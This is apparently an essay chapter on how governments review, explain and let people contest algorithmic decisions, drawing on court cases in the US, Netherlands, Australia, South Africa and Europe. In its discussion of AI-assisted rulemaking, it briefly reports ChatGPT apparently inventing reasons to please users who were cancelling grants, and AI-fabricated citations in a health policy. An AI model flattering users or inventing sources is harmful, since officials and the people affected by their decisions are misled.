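Many systems don't require reviewers to record a judgement of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes, for example, how staff using RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, press one button to confirm the system's assessment or another to change it. They agree with the system 96.8 per cent of the time. That figure does not prove that they approve its assessments without thinking, since careful reviewers would also almost always agree with a very accurate tool. To find out whether staff are reviewing carefully, an agency has to look at what they do when the tool is wrong.

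### A second source of variation

Human review may make outcomes harder to predict even when it corrects mistakes. Suppose that a model always gives the same yes-or-no recommendation for the same file, and that each official reverses 10 per cent of its recommendations. The formula for disagreement between two models also works for two officials, with reversals in place of errors. If the officials choose files independently of each other, both reverse the same 1 per cent of files and they disagree on 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 per cent. Without review, no result would have depended on which official handled the file. If the officials always reverse the same files, they never disagree. Review therefore keeps outcomes predictable only to the extent that officials agree about when the tool is wrong. An agency can measure that agreement cheaply by giving two officials the same files with the same recommendations.

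Evidence from American courts suggests that human reviewers will not all respond to algorithmic advice in the same way. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia found "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the recommendations. The same judge may also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal, so a defendant's chance of release depended partly on the timing of the election.

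Combining algorithmic and human judgement can make decisions less reliable. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on child welfare in which algorithms meant to help caseworkers had this effect. The caseworkers had to reconcile the algorithm's assessment with a clinical one, which made them more uncertain.

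For many agencies, however, the fairer comparison is with officials who have no tool and already disagree a great deal. A tool can reduce that disagreement if it mainly helps the weaker officials. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, found a hint of this in Colorado. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims worked on old cases, alternating between weeks with and without a language model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Senior staff then compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the model had helped draft.

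The model made no detectable difference to the average quality of the questionnaires, and it saved an average of only four seconds per case, which could be chance. But two of the officials said it often helped them find new topics to ask about. Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the model, and about as good with it. Two people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and better questions do not guarantee more consistent decisions about claims. Still, the result suggests that an agency should look at the differences between its officials as well as the average.

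### Green's objection to relying on reviewers

Governments often require human oversight without checking that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies create "a false sense of security". An agency can defend a doubtful system by pointing to the official who approves its output. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility for the algorithm, and the official may take the blame for an error she could not realistically have detected.

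Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the task at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the public approves.

The admissions experiment does not refute him. The officers were not swayed by which score they saw, but as Lee and colleagues point out, this does not mean they were supervising the models. The experiment does show that an agency can measure the effect of review, which his proposal requires. An agency could do this without 19,545 applicants by following the Los Angeles design, giving officials old files whose correct outcome it knows, along with some deliberately wrong recommendations. If officials caught only a fifth of the planted errors, the agency would have to assume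 that most real errors were reaching claimants.

An agency that tells the public its officials will catch the system's mistakes has made a factual claim, and it is better placed than any claimant to find out whether that is true. That is a reason to test the reviewers, even if, as agencies may object, this sets a higher standard than managers of ordinary staff usually face. If the reviewers do badly, the agency can give them more time or information, change what the tool shows them, or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

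## Whether people can contest decisions they could not foresee

When officials miss a system's mistake, the person affected may be the only one who can still catch it. She knows things about her own life that aren't in any database, and she has a reason to complain. But complaining helps only if she knows about the decision, can find out what it was based on and can reach someone able to change it. Courts and a royal commission have examined five systems whose results surprised people, and the obstacles to contesting those results were different in each.

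### A change that nobody announced

In Arkansas, Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) pays for helpers who dress and bathe disabled adults at home. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal research site midpage. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains in *Court Ordered Information* that in January 2016 it merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices, and began to set the hours with an algorithm. The algorithm sorted people into tiers and gave everyone in a tier the same hours, regardless of what a nurse thought.

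ARChoices served about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Judge* (2018). Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who found many of the program's errors, said most recipients went from about eight hours of help a day to about five, according to the newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. Seven people sued in January 2017. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average and that they had gone without food and stayed in soiled clothes as a result.

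They won because the department's public notice did not describe the new way of setting hours. Arkansas law requires agencies to announce new rules so that people can object. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the method for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. He did not have to decide whether the algorithm measured people's needs well. The state's Supreme Court had already ruled that the seven could go to court without first using the department's own appeals. That ruling mattered because an internal appeal might have corrected a mistake in one person's assessment but would probably have left the formula unchanged.

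The victory did not restore nurses' discretion to allocate hours. A federal official told the state that it could not use that discretion because the federal government had approved only the algorithm and would not approve a "subjective methodology", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The department adopted a new rule and the trial court lifted its ban, as the Arkansas Supreme Court noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

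In 2019 the state moved to a simpler algorithm, which found 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (2021), from the Eastern District of Arkansas, describes rules that required ten days' notice of a cut and kept care in place while a prompt appeal was pending. But *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, says many people lost their care immediately, although the lawyers had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

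This time the claimants also sued the responsible officials personally. American officials can usually avoid paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022) that adequate notice of a cut in benefits was such a right. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to improve its notices and appeals. The simpler software had not made decisions easier to contest, because the department was not following the rules on notice and appeals.

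### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicted, and it used low ratings as a reason to end teachers' employment. A private company, SAS, owned the software and treated its workings as a trade secret. Teachers received their scores but could not recalculate them, and neither could an expert working for their union with the limited access the company allowed.

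The scores also depended on one another. If the district corrected the data for one teacher, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's score. The district therefore had a reason not to correct a known mistake.

In 2017 a federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The court rejected a separate claim that the method was irrational, since a rough measure of teaching can still be rational. The district settled a few months later and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that remained unverified. The teachers did not have to prove that a particular score was wrong, which would have been close to impossible.

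The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from several public bodies to pick out people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The law also didn't require the government to tell people it had flagged them, so they might never find out that there was anything to contest.

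Civil society organisations therefore challenged the legislation itself. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life, because the system, SyRI, was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But they could not establish whether SyRI was a simple decision tree or had learned from data, because the government had not given them the means to verify its description of the system.

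### Appeals that left the rule alone

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could follow. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The law based her benefit on what she actually earned each fortnight, but the scheme spread her yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each. It then demanded that she repay her benefits for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, unless she could produce evidence of her real earnings, sometimes from years earlier.

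Hundreds of thousands of people received such demands, and the letters did not make the averaging clear. Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal found that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those decisions but kept pursuing its other cases. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public, so most people never learned that others had won with an argument they could have used.

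The government conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". For more than two years before that concession, people had been able to contest individual debts successfully without affecting the rule that produced them.

South Africa's appeals offered less, even to the individual applicant. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and several government databases every month. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala described how the bank check disqualified anyone who had received more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a loan or cash held for a relative. The databases were often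 out of date, so a former student could still appear to be receiving student aid.

Someone refused because of a loan could appeal only online and could not submit evidence that had not been in the application. The application form had no place for such evidence either. The organisations that brought the case said that 99 per cent of appeals were rejected, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). An appeal that applies the same test to the same data will nearly always give the same answer, so the figure would be weak evidence if an agency cited it to show that its original decisions were sound.

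The number of wrongful refusals is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. Researchers inferred this from the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual files. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations took effect in April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes this fall to the digital application process. However, the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which must account for some of the drop.

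The government did not dispute sworn statements from people whom the checks had wrongly excluded. In January 2025 Twala declared the online-only application, the bank and database checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the government was using these to save money by keeping eligible people out. He fixed the appeal rule, which said that applicants "may not" submit new evidence, by deleting the "not".

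His ruling is not final. He gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, as Damons reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (2025). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not given judgment three months later, according to her *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). Meanwhile, the Treasury has pressed the grants agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case.

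At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that having people process the applications would cause "administrative paralysis", as Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026). He admitted that outdated records could wrongly exclude an applicant, but said the applicant could appeal and have the records corrected. That defence depends on the appeal accepting new evidence, and the government had conceded in the High Court that its regulations did not allow new evidence on appeal.

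### What the five disputes mean for the main positions

Houston's is the only one of these systems that certainly learned from data.

| System | Class | Main obstacle to a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | Hand-coded | No proper notice of the new method; later, cuts before appeals |
| Houston teacher scores | Statistical model trained on data | Trade secrecy, and scores that depended on one another |
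| Robodebt | Hand-coded | An unlawful rule that survived successful appeals |
| SyRI | Unknown, because the government kept it secret | No notice to the people it flagged |
| South African grant checks | Hand-coded | Appeals that excluded new evidence |

A ban on black-box models would have left at least three of the five systems in operation. People who think government must explain its decisions can reply that they want much more than readable code, and the secrecy in Houston and the Netherlands supports their argument. South Africa is a harder case for them because the regulations there were public. An applicant could have understood exactly why she failed the bank check, but an explanation is of little practical use to someone who is not allowed to contest the decision.

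None of the disputes shows that a well-tested model decides worse than officials. Coglianese and Lehr, who defend machine learning in government, would have asked each agency for its error rate before it began using its system. But their argument depends on the agency wanting to make fewer mistakes. A wrongful refusal costs the claimant money and saves the government money. South Africa kept using databases that it accepted were unreliable. If an agency has a financial reason to tolerate errors, someone outside it must be able to make it correct them.

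The Arkansas case should worry those who favour monitored experiments. When the judge barred the algorithm, the state had no other method that the federal government would approve. Keeping trained nurses on the payroll would not have solved this. An agency that promises to switch off a failing system also needs legal permission to decide claims some other way.

### What contesting a decision requires

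*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of American officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. It lists different reasons an automated decision can be wrong. The developers may have trained the system on bad data, or the software may misstate the law. The facts about the person may be false or irrelevant. An official may misread the output. A system that works with probabilities will also get some cases wrong even when everyone does their job properly.

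A claimant can usually spot only factual errors. It took a lawyer with more than 150 clients to find many of the errors in the Arkansas software, because a wrong formula is much easier to recognise across many cases than in one. When a probabilistic system errs without any fault in its design, there may be nothing for a claimant or lawyer to find.

Contesting a decision starts with notice, and Landau and colleagues describe two kinds. The public should hear about a system before the agency adopts it, so that people can object before it harms anyone. Each person should also learn that an automated process helped decide her case. The Arkansas department failed at public notice in 2015, and the Dutch government did not provide individual notice.

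The person then needs to see the data the agency used about her and a reason specific enough to rebut. A South African applicant who is told only that her income was too high doesn't know what to dispute. If the agency says it counted a deposit of R700 on 3 May as income, she can reply that it was a loan from her sister. A hand-coded system can produce a reason like this automatically if its designers plan for it. With a black-box model, the agency can list the data but may not know which fact determined the decision. Landau and colleagues conclude that if a decision can seriously harm people, designers must choose a technique that those people or their representatives can understand, and they accept that this may rule out some kinds of AI.

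They also want decisions to be reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. An agency would have to keep both the file and the version of the system it used. A claimant's expert could then change one fact at a time and see whether the result changed. This test is harder with language models. If a model sometimes changes its answer when nothing in the file has changed, a single different result doesn't show that the changed fact mattered, and the expert would have to run each version of the file many times.

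The reviewer must be able to consider things the system left out. Landau and colleagues give the example of a law that grants treatment when it is a "medical necessity". A program might test for this with ten factors, but the patient should be able to rely on an eleventh if it is relevant to the legal standard. Otherwise, the programmers' list has in effect replaced the law. The reviewer also needs the power to change the result, which in Houston would have meant correcting one teacher's score without waiting for a new analysis of everyone's.

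Finally, a successful challenge should help other people in the same position. Griffen's order covered every beneficiary in Arkansas, while the early tribunal decisions on Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed. When a reviewer finds a fault in a rule or a data source, the agency could be required to find and correct similar cases without waiting for more appeals. Software should make this easier, since the agency can rerun old files once it has repaired the fault. Landau and colleagues also suggest monitoring the number of challenges, because a high rate may reveal a flaw. A low rate is less informative, since people may not have understood the decision or may have given up.

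### What affected people say they need

Most of these requirements come from lawyers and computer scientists. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports interviews with people about what they would need if a public authority used an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals. They described contesting a decision as something people do together. They wanted help understanding what had happened, and their ability to respond depended on the officials they dealt with and on third parties who could support them.

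This fits the decided cases, in which a legal aid lawyer, a teachers' union and campaigning organisations did work that very few individuals could have done alone. Landau and colleagues observe that people on low incomes often cannot pay a lawyer or take time off work for a hearing, and that free legal services have little spare capacity. An agency that sends claimants a perfect explanation may still receive few challenges if they have nobody to help them use it. Paying for independent advisers could do more to help people contest decisions than further work on the explanation.

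Yurrita Semperena also ran an online experiment, in which explanations and the chance to appeal made people see a decision process as fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect, although a later study in the same dissertation found that human involvement improved people's views. These findings show what people value, but a process can seem fairer without correcting more mistakes, even if it offers an appeal, as South Africa's did.

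### Deciding the case afresh

A reviewer does not always need to know why a model refused a claim, because she can put the output aside, look at the evidence and apply the law herself. Twala thought that the South African appeal should become "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits". If the question is whether an applicant earned more than R624 last month, her payslips and an explanation of each deposit will settle it, however the first decision was made. In this way, people could contest decisions made even by a model that nobody can interpret or predict.

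Running the model again should not replace having a person examine the claim. Suppose a language model wrongly refuses a particular eligible claimant 70 per cent of the time. If she may ask for two more runs and needs only one approval, her chance of success rises from 30 to 66 per cent. But if the model correctly refuses an ineligible claimant 90 per cent of the time, the same rule raises his chance from 10 to 27 per cent. The extra runs reward both claimants for persisting, without anyone examining their claims.

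The reviewer should also form her own view before she sees the system's recommendation. In the Los Angeles experiment with food stamp questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did much worse than those who worked alone. An appeal officer who starts from the refusal letter may be influenced in the same way.

The obvious objection to proper appeals is cost, which can be roughly estimated for South Africa's grant system. About 15 million people are on the system and about 8.5 million are paid, leaving 6.5 million unpaid. If an official needed 20 minutes for each case and worked 150 hours a month, examining all 15 million cases every month would take about 33,000 officials. If a tenth of the unpaid people appealed each month, deciding their appeals afresh would take about 1,400. The time per case and the appeal rate are guesses, but the comparison suggests that "administrative paralysis"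 is a better argument against abolishing automation than against proper appeals.

A full rehearing can still come too late. Twala noted that even a broader appeal would leave applicants waiting when they may not know where their next meal will come from. Someone who already receives a benefit can keep it during the appeal, as the Arkansas rules provided, but a new applicant has no payments to continue. The government could pay her provisionally and accept that it will not recover some of the money. Otherwise it has to make fewer mistakes, which in South Africa would mean repairing the databases.

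Rehearing a case also requires a legal standard that exists apart from the system. If Arkansas law had promised each person the care she needed, a nurse could have visited her and decided how much that was. Under a rule that sets the number of hours for each tier, a reviewer can check that the person is in the right tier but has no other basis for giving her more. Danielle Johnson was in a similar position with her universal credit, since an official who recalculated it correctly would have reached the same odd figure. People in cases like these have to challenge the rule itself, and to do that they need to know what it is.

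Fraud flags are the hardest decisions to review afresh. An investigation can establish that a woman did not cheat, but by then officials have searched her records and perhaps visited her home. If she asks a reviewer to decide again whether officials should have selected her, the reviewer has no entitlement rules to apply and can only judge whether the grounds for suspicion were good enough. To do that, the reviewer must examine the indicators, which the Dutch government refused to disclose.

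## Where courts and legislatures have drawn the line

Courts usually review a system only after it has harmed someone, but the French Constitutional Council can examine a statute before it takes effect. In 2018 a group of senators asked it to strike down a law that let public bodies decide individual cases by algorithm alone. They were especially worried about algorithms that learn, and few legal arguments come closer to objecting to unpredictability itself. Because these algorithms can revise the rules they apply, the senators argued, an agency would not know which rule had decided a case, and it could not publish the rule beforehand because nobody could predict it.

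In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law but accepted part of that argument. An agency may let an algorithm assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria that people have defined in advance. The agency must also control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The judges concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless the agency controls and validates the revisions.

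The law also requires the agency to state in each decision that it was based on an algorithm, and to disclose the algorithm's main features if the person asks. If a protected secret prevents this disclosure, the agency may not decide by algorithm alone. When someone appeals within the agency, officials may not base their decision only on the algorithm. A court can demand to know how the algorithm works. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health, so an agency could hardly decide a disability claim this way.

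The French test is clear about uncontrolled change but less clear about other sources of unpredictability. A neural network that an agency trains once and leaves alone does not revise its rules, but nobody defined those rules in advance, and the agency would struggle to explain them in detail. With a rented language model, the supplier makes the changes. The ban refers to algorithms that revise themselves, but an agency that has not checked a supplier's update has no more control over the new version than if the model had rewritten itself. Danielle Johnson's benefit calculation would probably pass, because people wrote its rule in advance.

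According to Lanna's *France* (2026), these conditions still apply, and agencies must disclose the source code of their algorithms. French public bodies build most of their own systems, including those for family allowances, income tax and university places, which should make them easier to control. Police and security tools more often come from companies. For example, four firms supplied the software that analysed video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics.

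### Discretion in Germany and the responsible official in Italy

German law restricts automation by the kind of decision rather than the kind of software. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when the law permits but does not require it to do something, such as revoke a permit. It has a margin of judgement when it makes the final decision on whether a vague standard is met, as examiners do when they grade an essay.

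This rule is a sensible way to limit unpredictability. If the law allows only one answer, a surprising output is either correct or a mistake that a court can identify. When several answers are lawful, the result alone doesn't show whether the system weighed the case properly or picked one at random. The rule keeps language models from deciding alone in the cases where they are least stable. It does not prevent a clear law from producing odd results, and it does not apply when an official makes the final decision.

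Its reach is also narrower than it first appears. Tax and social security, which make up much of the state's routine work with individuals, have their own procedural codes. These codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and they do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The general act also requires an authority that automates to take account of relevant facts a person puts forward that the program would not have picked up, which is the kind of protection South Africa's grant applicants needed.

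Italy's courts addressed the problem before its legislature did. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to posts across the country, sending some of them far from home. The court approved of automation in principle but required the algorithm to be "knowable", including who wrote it, what data it used, what it prioritized and how it reached decisions. In another ruling that December, the court saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, as Germany does.

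Iorio (2026), in *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, explains that knowability requires that the person affected be able to understand the reasoning behind a decision, not just access the documents, even when an AI system determines its content. Italian case law also requires a human official to adopt the final measure, although a digital tool may assist. Law 132 of 2025 similarly allows AI to support administrative decisions, but a person remains solely responsible for them.

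Italy thus permits AI in a wider range of decisions than Germany and relies more heavily on review by the official who signs, which does not always protect people. Knowability is the stricter requirement, because an official can take responsibility for a black-box model's recommendation but cannot show a claimant the legal reasoning behind it if nobody knows what it was.

### Britain's safeguards and the duty to inquire

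British data protection law used to restrict fully automated decisions in much the same way as EU law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed those restrictions and put more weight on safeguards, which are in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026 they have covered significant decisions that use personal data and are made without meaningful human involvement. Whoever makes such a decision must tell the person about it, let her respond, bring in a human if she asks for one and give her a way to challenge the outcome (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

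These rights do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose a model recommends refusing two claimants. The agency refuses one automatically, while an official looks through the other's file and agrees with the model. Only the claimant who was refused automatically can rely on Article 22C. The other may still have an ordinary appeal or judicial review, but she has no right under this article to learn that a model was involved.

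If officials approve nearly everything a tool recommends, a claimant could argue that their involvement is not "meaningful". But a high approval rate alone does not prove this, and Article 22C does not explicitly require agencies to test how well their officials catch a tool's mistakes.

Huq argues that an older principle can help to fill the gap. In a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The council had planned to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council dropped the plan, which left it little time to select grammar school pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan,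 but the House of Lords held that he had not found out enough. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

On Huq's argument, an official who relies on an AI recommendation needs some information about whether the tool is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts in the claimant's file. How much the official needs to know would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the tool. For a disability benefit, a reasonable inquiry might cover whether anyone had tested the tool on similar claims, whether the agency was still using the tested version, and how often the tool gave different recommendations for the same file. The Los Angeles caseworkers' experience suggests that officials would need test results to answer these questions.

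The duty to inquire is not very demanding. Authorities mainly decide for themselves how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Judges confirmed this in 2014 in a dispute over where to rebury Richard III. A challenger must show that the missing information was so important that the decision was irrational without it, not just that further inquiries would have been sensible.

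The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests stricter review where important rights are at stake. Huq thinks judges can keep the existing standard, because what a rational official needs to know already varies with the circumstances. Huq's approach is easier for courts to adopt because it requires no new doctrine. Under it, a court would rule against an agency that had done no testing and still followed its tool in nearly every case, but might not rule against one that had tested badly.

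Even a strict version of the duty would mainly require an authority to know how unstable a tool is, without limiting how much the tool's answers may vary. An authority that knew this could lawfully use an unstable tool if it had a rational reason for relying on it anyway.

### What American courts ask

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows American courts to set aside federal agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In a leading 1983 case, the Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency must consider the factors that matter under the statute it is applying and may not ignore an important aspect of the problem. Courts defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

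This standard covers decisions about individuals, but much of the recent debate about AI concerns rulemaking. In rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites public comment and then explains its final version. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, tests the standard on three invented rules.

In one example, a financial regulator uses a model to find companies likely to break its rules, and notices that those lending securities for short periods are flagged unusually often. Its enforcement records show the same pattern, so it requires such companies to disclose more. The agency can easily defend this rule because it can justify it without the model.

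In another example, the Food and Drug Administration has a model that predicts serious side effects. According to the model, oral drugs with a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients are very dangerous to children. Nobody knows why, and past data do not confirm it, but the model has done well in tests. The agency requires manufacturers of such drugs to do extra testing. The remaining example is a disability programme whose model approves the claims most likely to succeed and moves the least promising ones to the back of the queue.

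An agency could probably defend both of these rules with what the note calls "second-order" evidence, meaning evidence about how people designed, trained and tested the model. Coglianese and Lehr rely on the same kind of evidence. The note agrees that this evidence would often satisfy a court but doubts that it would serve the purposes of the law. A carefully designed model can still produce an irrational rule, and some failures are hard to notice. For example, if a statute requires the agency to consider three factors, the agency can feed all three into the model, but the model might put 99.99 per cent of the weight on two of them.

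Judges may also find the evidence hard to assess. In a case about beluga whales in Alaska, a court reviewed a statistical model that included a variable for belugas killed by orcas. A judge can ask whether an assumption about orcas is reasonable, but a dispute about a neural network might be over which optimisation algorithm the engineers should have used. The note therefore recommends more scrutiny after a rule takes effect, when people can see what the model does.

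That seems right, but what later scrutiny can achieve depends on the rule. The extra tests under the drug rule would show whether the prediction was correct. The disability model would produce much less evidence. It learned from officials' past decisions, so its predictions could match those decisions perfectly and repeat their mistakes. People at the back of the queue would also wait longer for the hearing that might prove the model wrong.

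### The dispute over rules that AI helps to write

In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. According to ProPublica, the presenter said that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One staff member recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. Staff pointed out that the department's rules prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions.

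The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI for a more modest task, judging whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). On a panel covered in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. But another panellist warned that officials could set such a tool to ignore every comment that mentions race.

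People disagree about how much the federal government should use AI in rulemaking. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) thinks agencies should not use it at all, but because they already do, the group also recommends ways to limit the harm. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) gives many reasons to think that current language models can help, and calls for principles to guide their use.

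The legal disagreement is about whether the way an agency produced a rule matters if the agency's published reasons are good. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, think it usually does not. A court will ask whether the final rule rests on evidence, responds to significant comments and considers alternatives. If it does, the judges will probably not investigate the software used to produce it. An agency would be safer asking a model for three options and explaining its choice than adopting the only option the model gave. A judge who already doubted the agency's reasons might doubt them more on learning that AI had supplied them.

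Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, sees a problem with judging the text alone. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she points out that agencies do not say which rules AI helped to write and that readers often cannot tell. Courts ordinarily presume that officials have done their work properly, so someone who wants to argue that a model made the policy choice must overcome that presumption without the facts to do it.

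The law may not require agencies to disclose this. The policy lawyer Jordan Ascher says it is not obvious that the APA's disclosure requirements cover every use of AI. He suggests that members of the public submit comments making a legal case for disclosure, because the agency probably has to respond to them. Even a willing agency may lack the information. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that courts need to know at least how a model was trained, and that the federal rules for buying commercial AI systems are badly suited to getting that information.

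Two court cases in 2026 give some support to both Dooling and her opponents. In April 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. To help choose which grants to cancel, they had asked ChatGPT whether each project related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). ChatGPT applied the DEI label to a plan to digitise fragile flap books from a medical library, on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) thought ChatGPT might have invented reasons to please users who were evidently looking for them.

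The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The court held that the record had to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and the government then produced about 3,700 more. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. None of these three grounds was that ChatGPT was unreliable. The case still matters for AI decisions because the prompts and outputs became part of the record. But the plaintiffs had a strong reason to sue because they had lost their grants, and they learned about ChatGPT only because the court looked beyond the government's original documents.

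The other case concerned grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The federal health department issued a new policy whose supporting documents cited seven articles. Geigner (2026) reports in *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* that two appeared not to exist and three others were not in the journals named. Judge Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" and found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious". His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of 19 August 2026 blocks the policy while the case continues.

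An official who had invented the articles without AI would have faced the same trouble, as Jones and Ünel would expect. The case also supports Dooling's concern, because the judge suspected AI only after its mistakes became visible. If a model had cited real studies and written plausible reasons for a choice nobody had thought about, the judge would have had no such clue.

### Testing as a legal duty

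The most specific American duties to test AI come from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the supplier will not share the model or its data, the agency can query the model and study the answers. The agency must also train the system's operators and provide human oversight, in addition to the impact assessments, monitoring and appeals already described.

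The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply, after which they were supposed to stop using any system that did not meet its requirements. Their chief AI officers can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum comes closer than the APA to dealing with unpredictability, since an agency that follows it should at least discover how its system behaves. However, it sets no limit on error rates or instability, and most high-impact systems in the federal inventory still lacked some of the required information. It is also harder for a claimant to enforce than a statute, and easier for a president to withdraw, because it is an instruction to agencies.

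The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties through legislation. Its list of "high-risk" systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and many used in policing, asylum and education. Developers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A language model that often gave different decisions on the same benefit claim would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, although the Act gives no figure for how consistent a system has to be.

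The Act is also more permissive than France towards systems that keep learning. A developer can specify in advance how the system may change, and changes within those limits do not require a new assessment. Before first using the system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must also monitor the system, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role, even if an official made the decision. This right would cover many people whom Britain's Article 22C leaves out.

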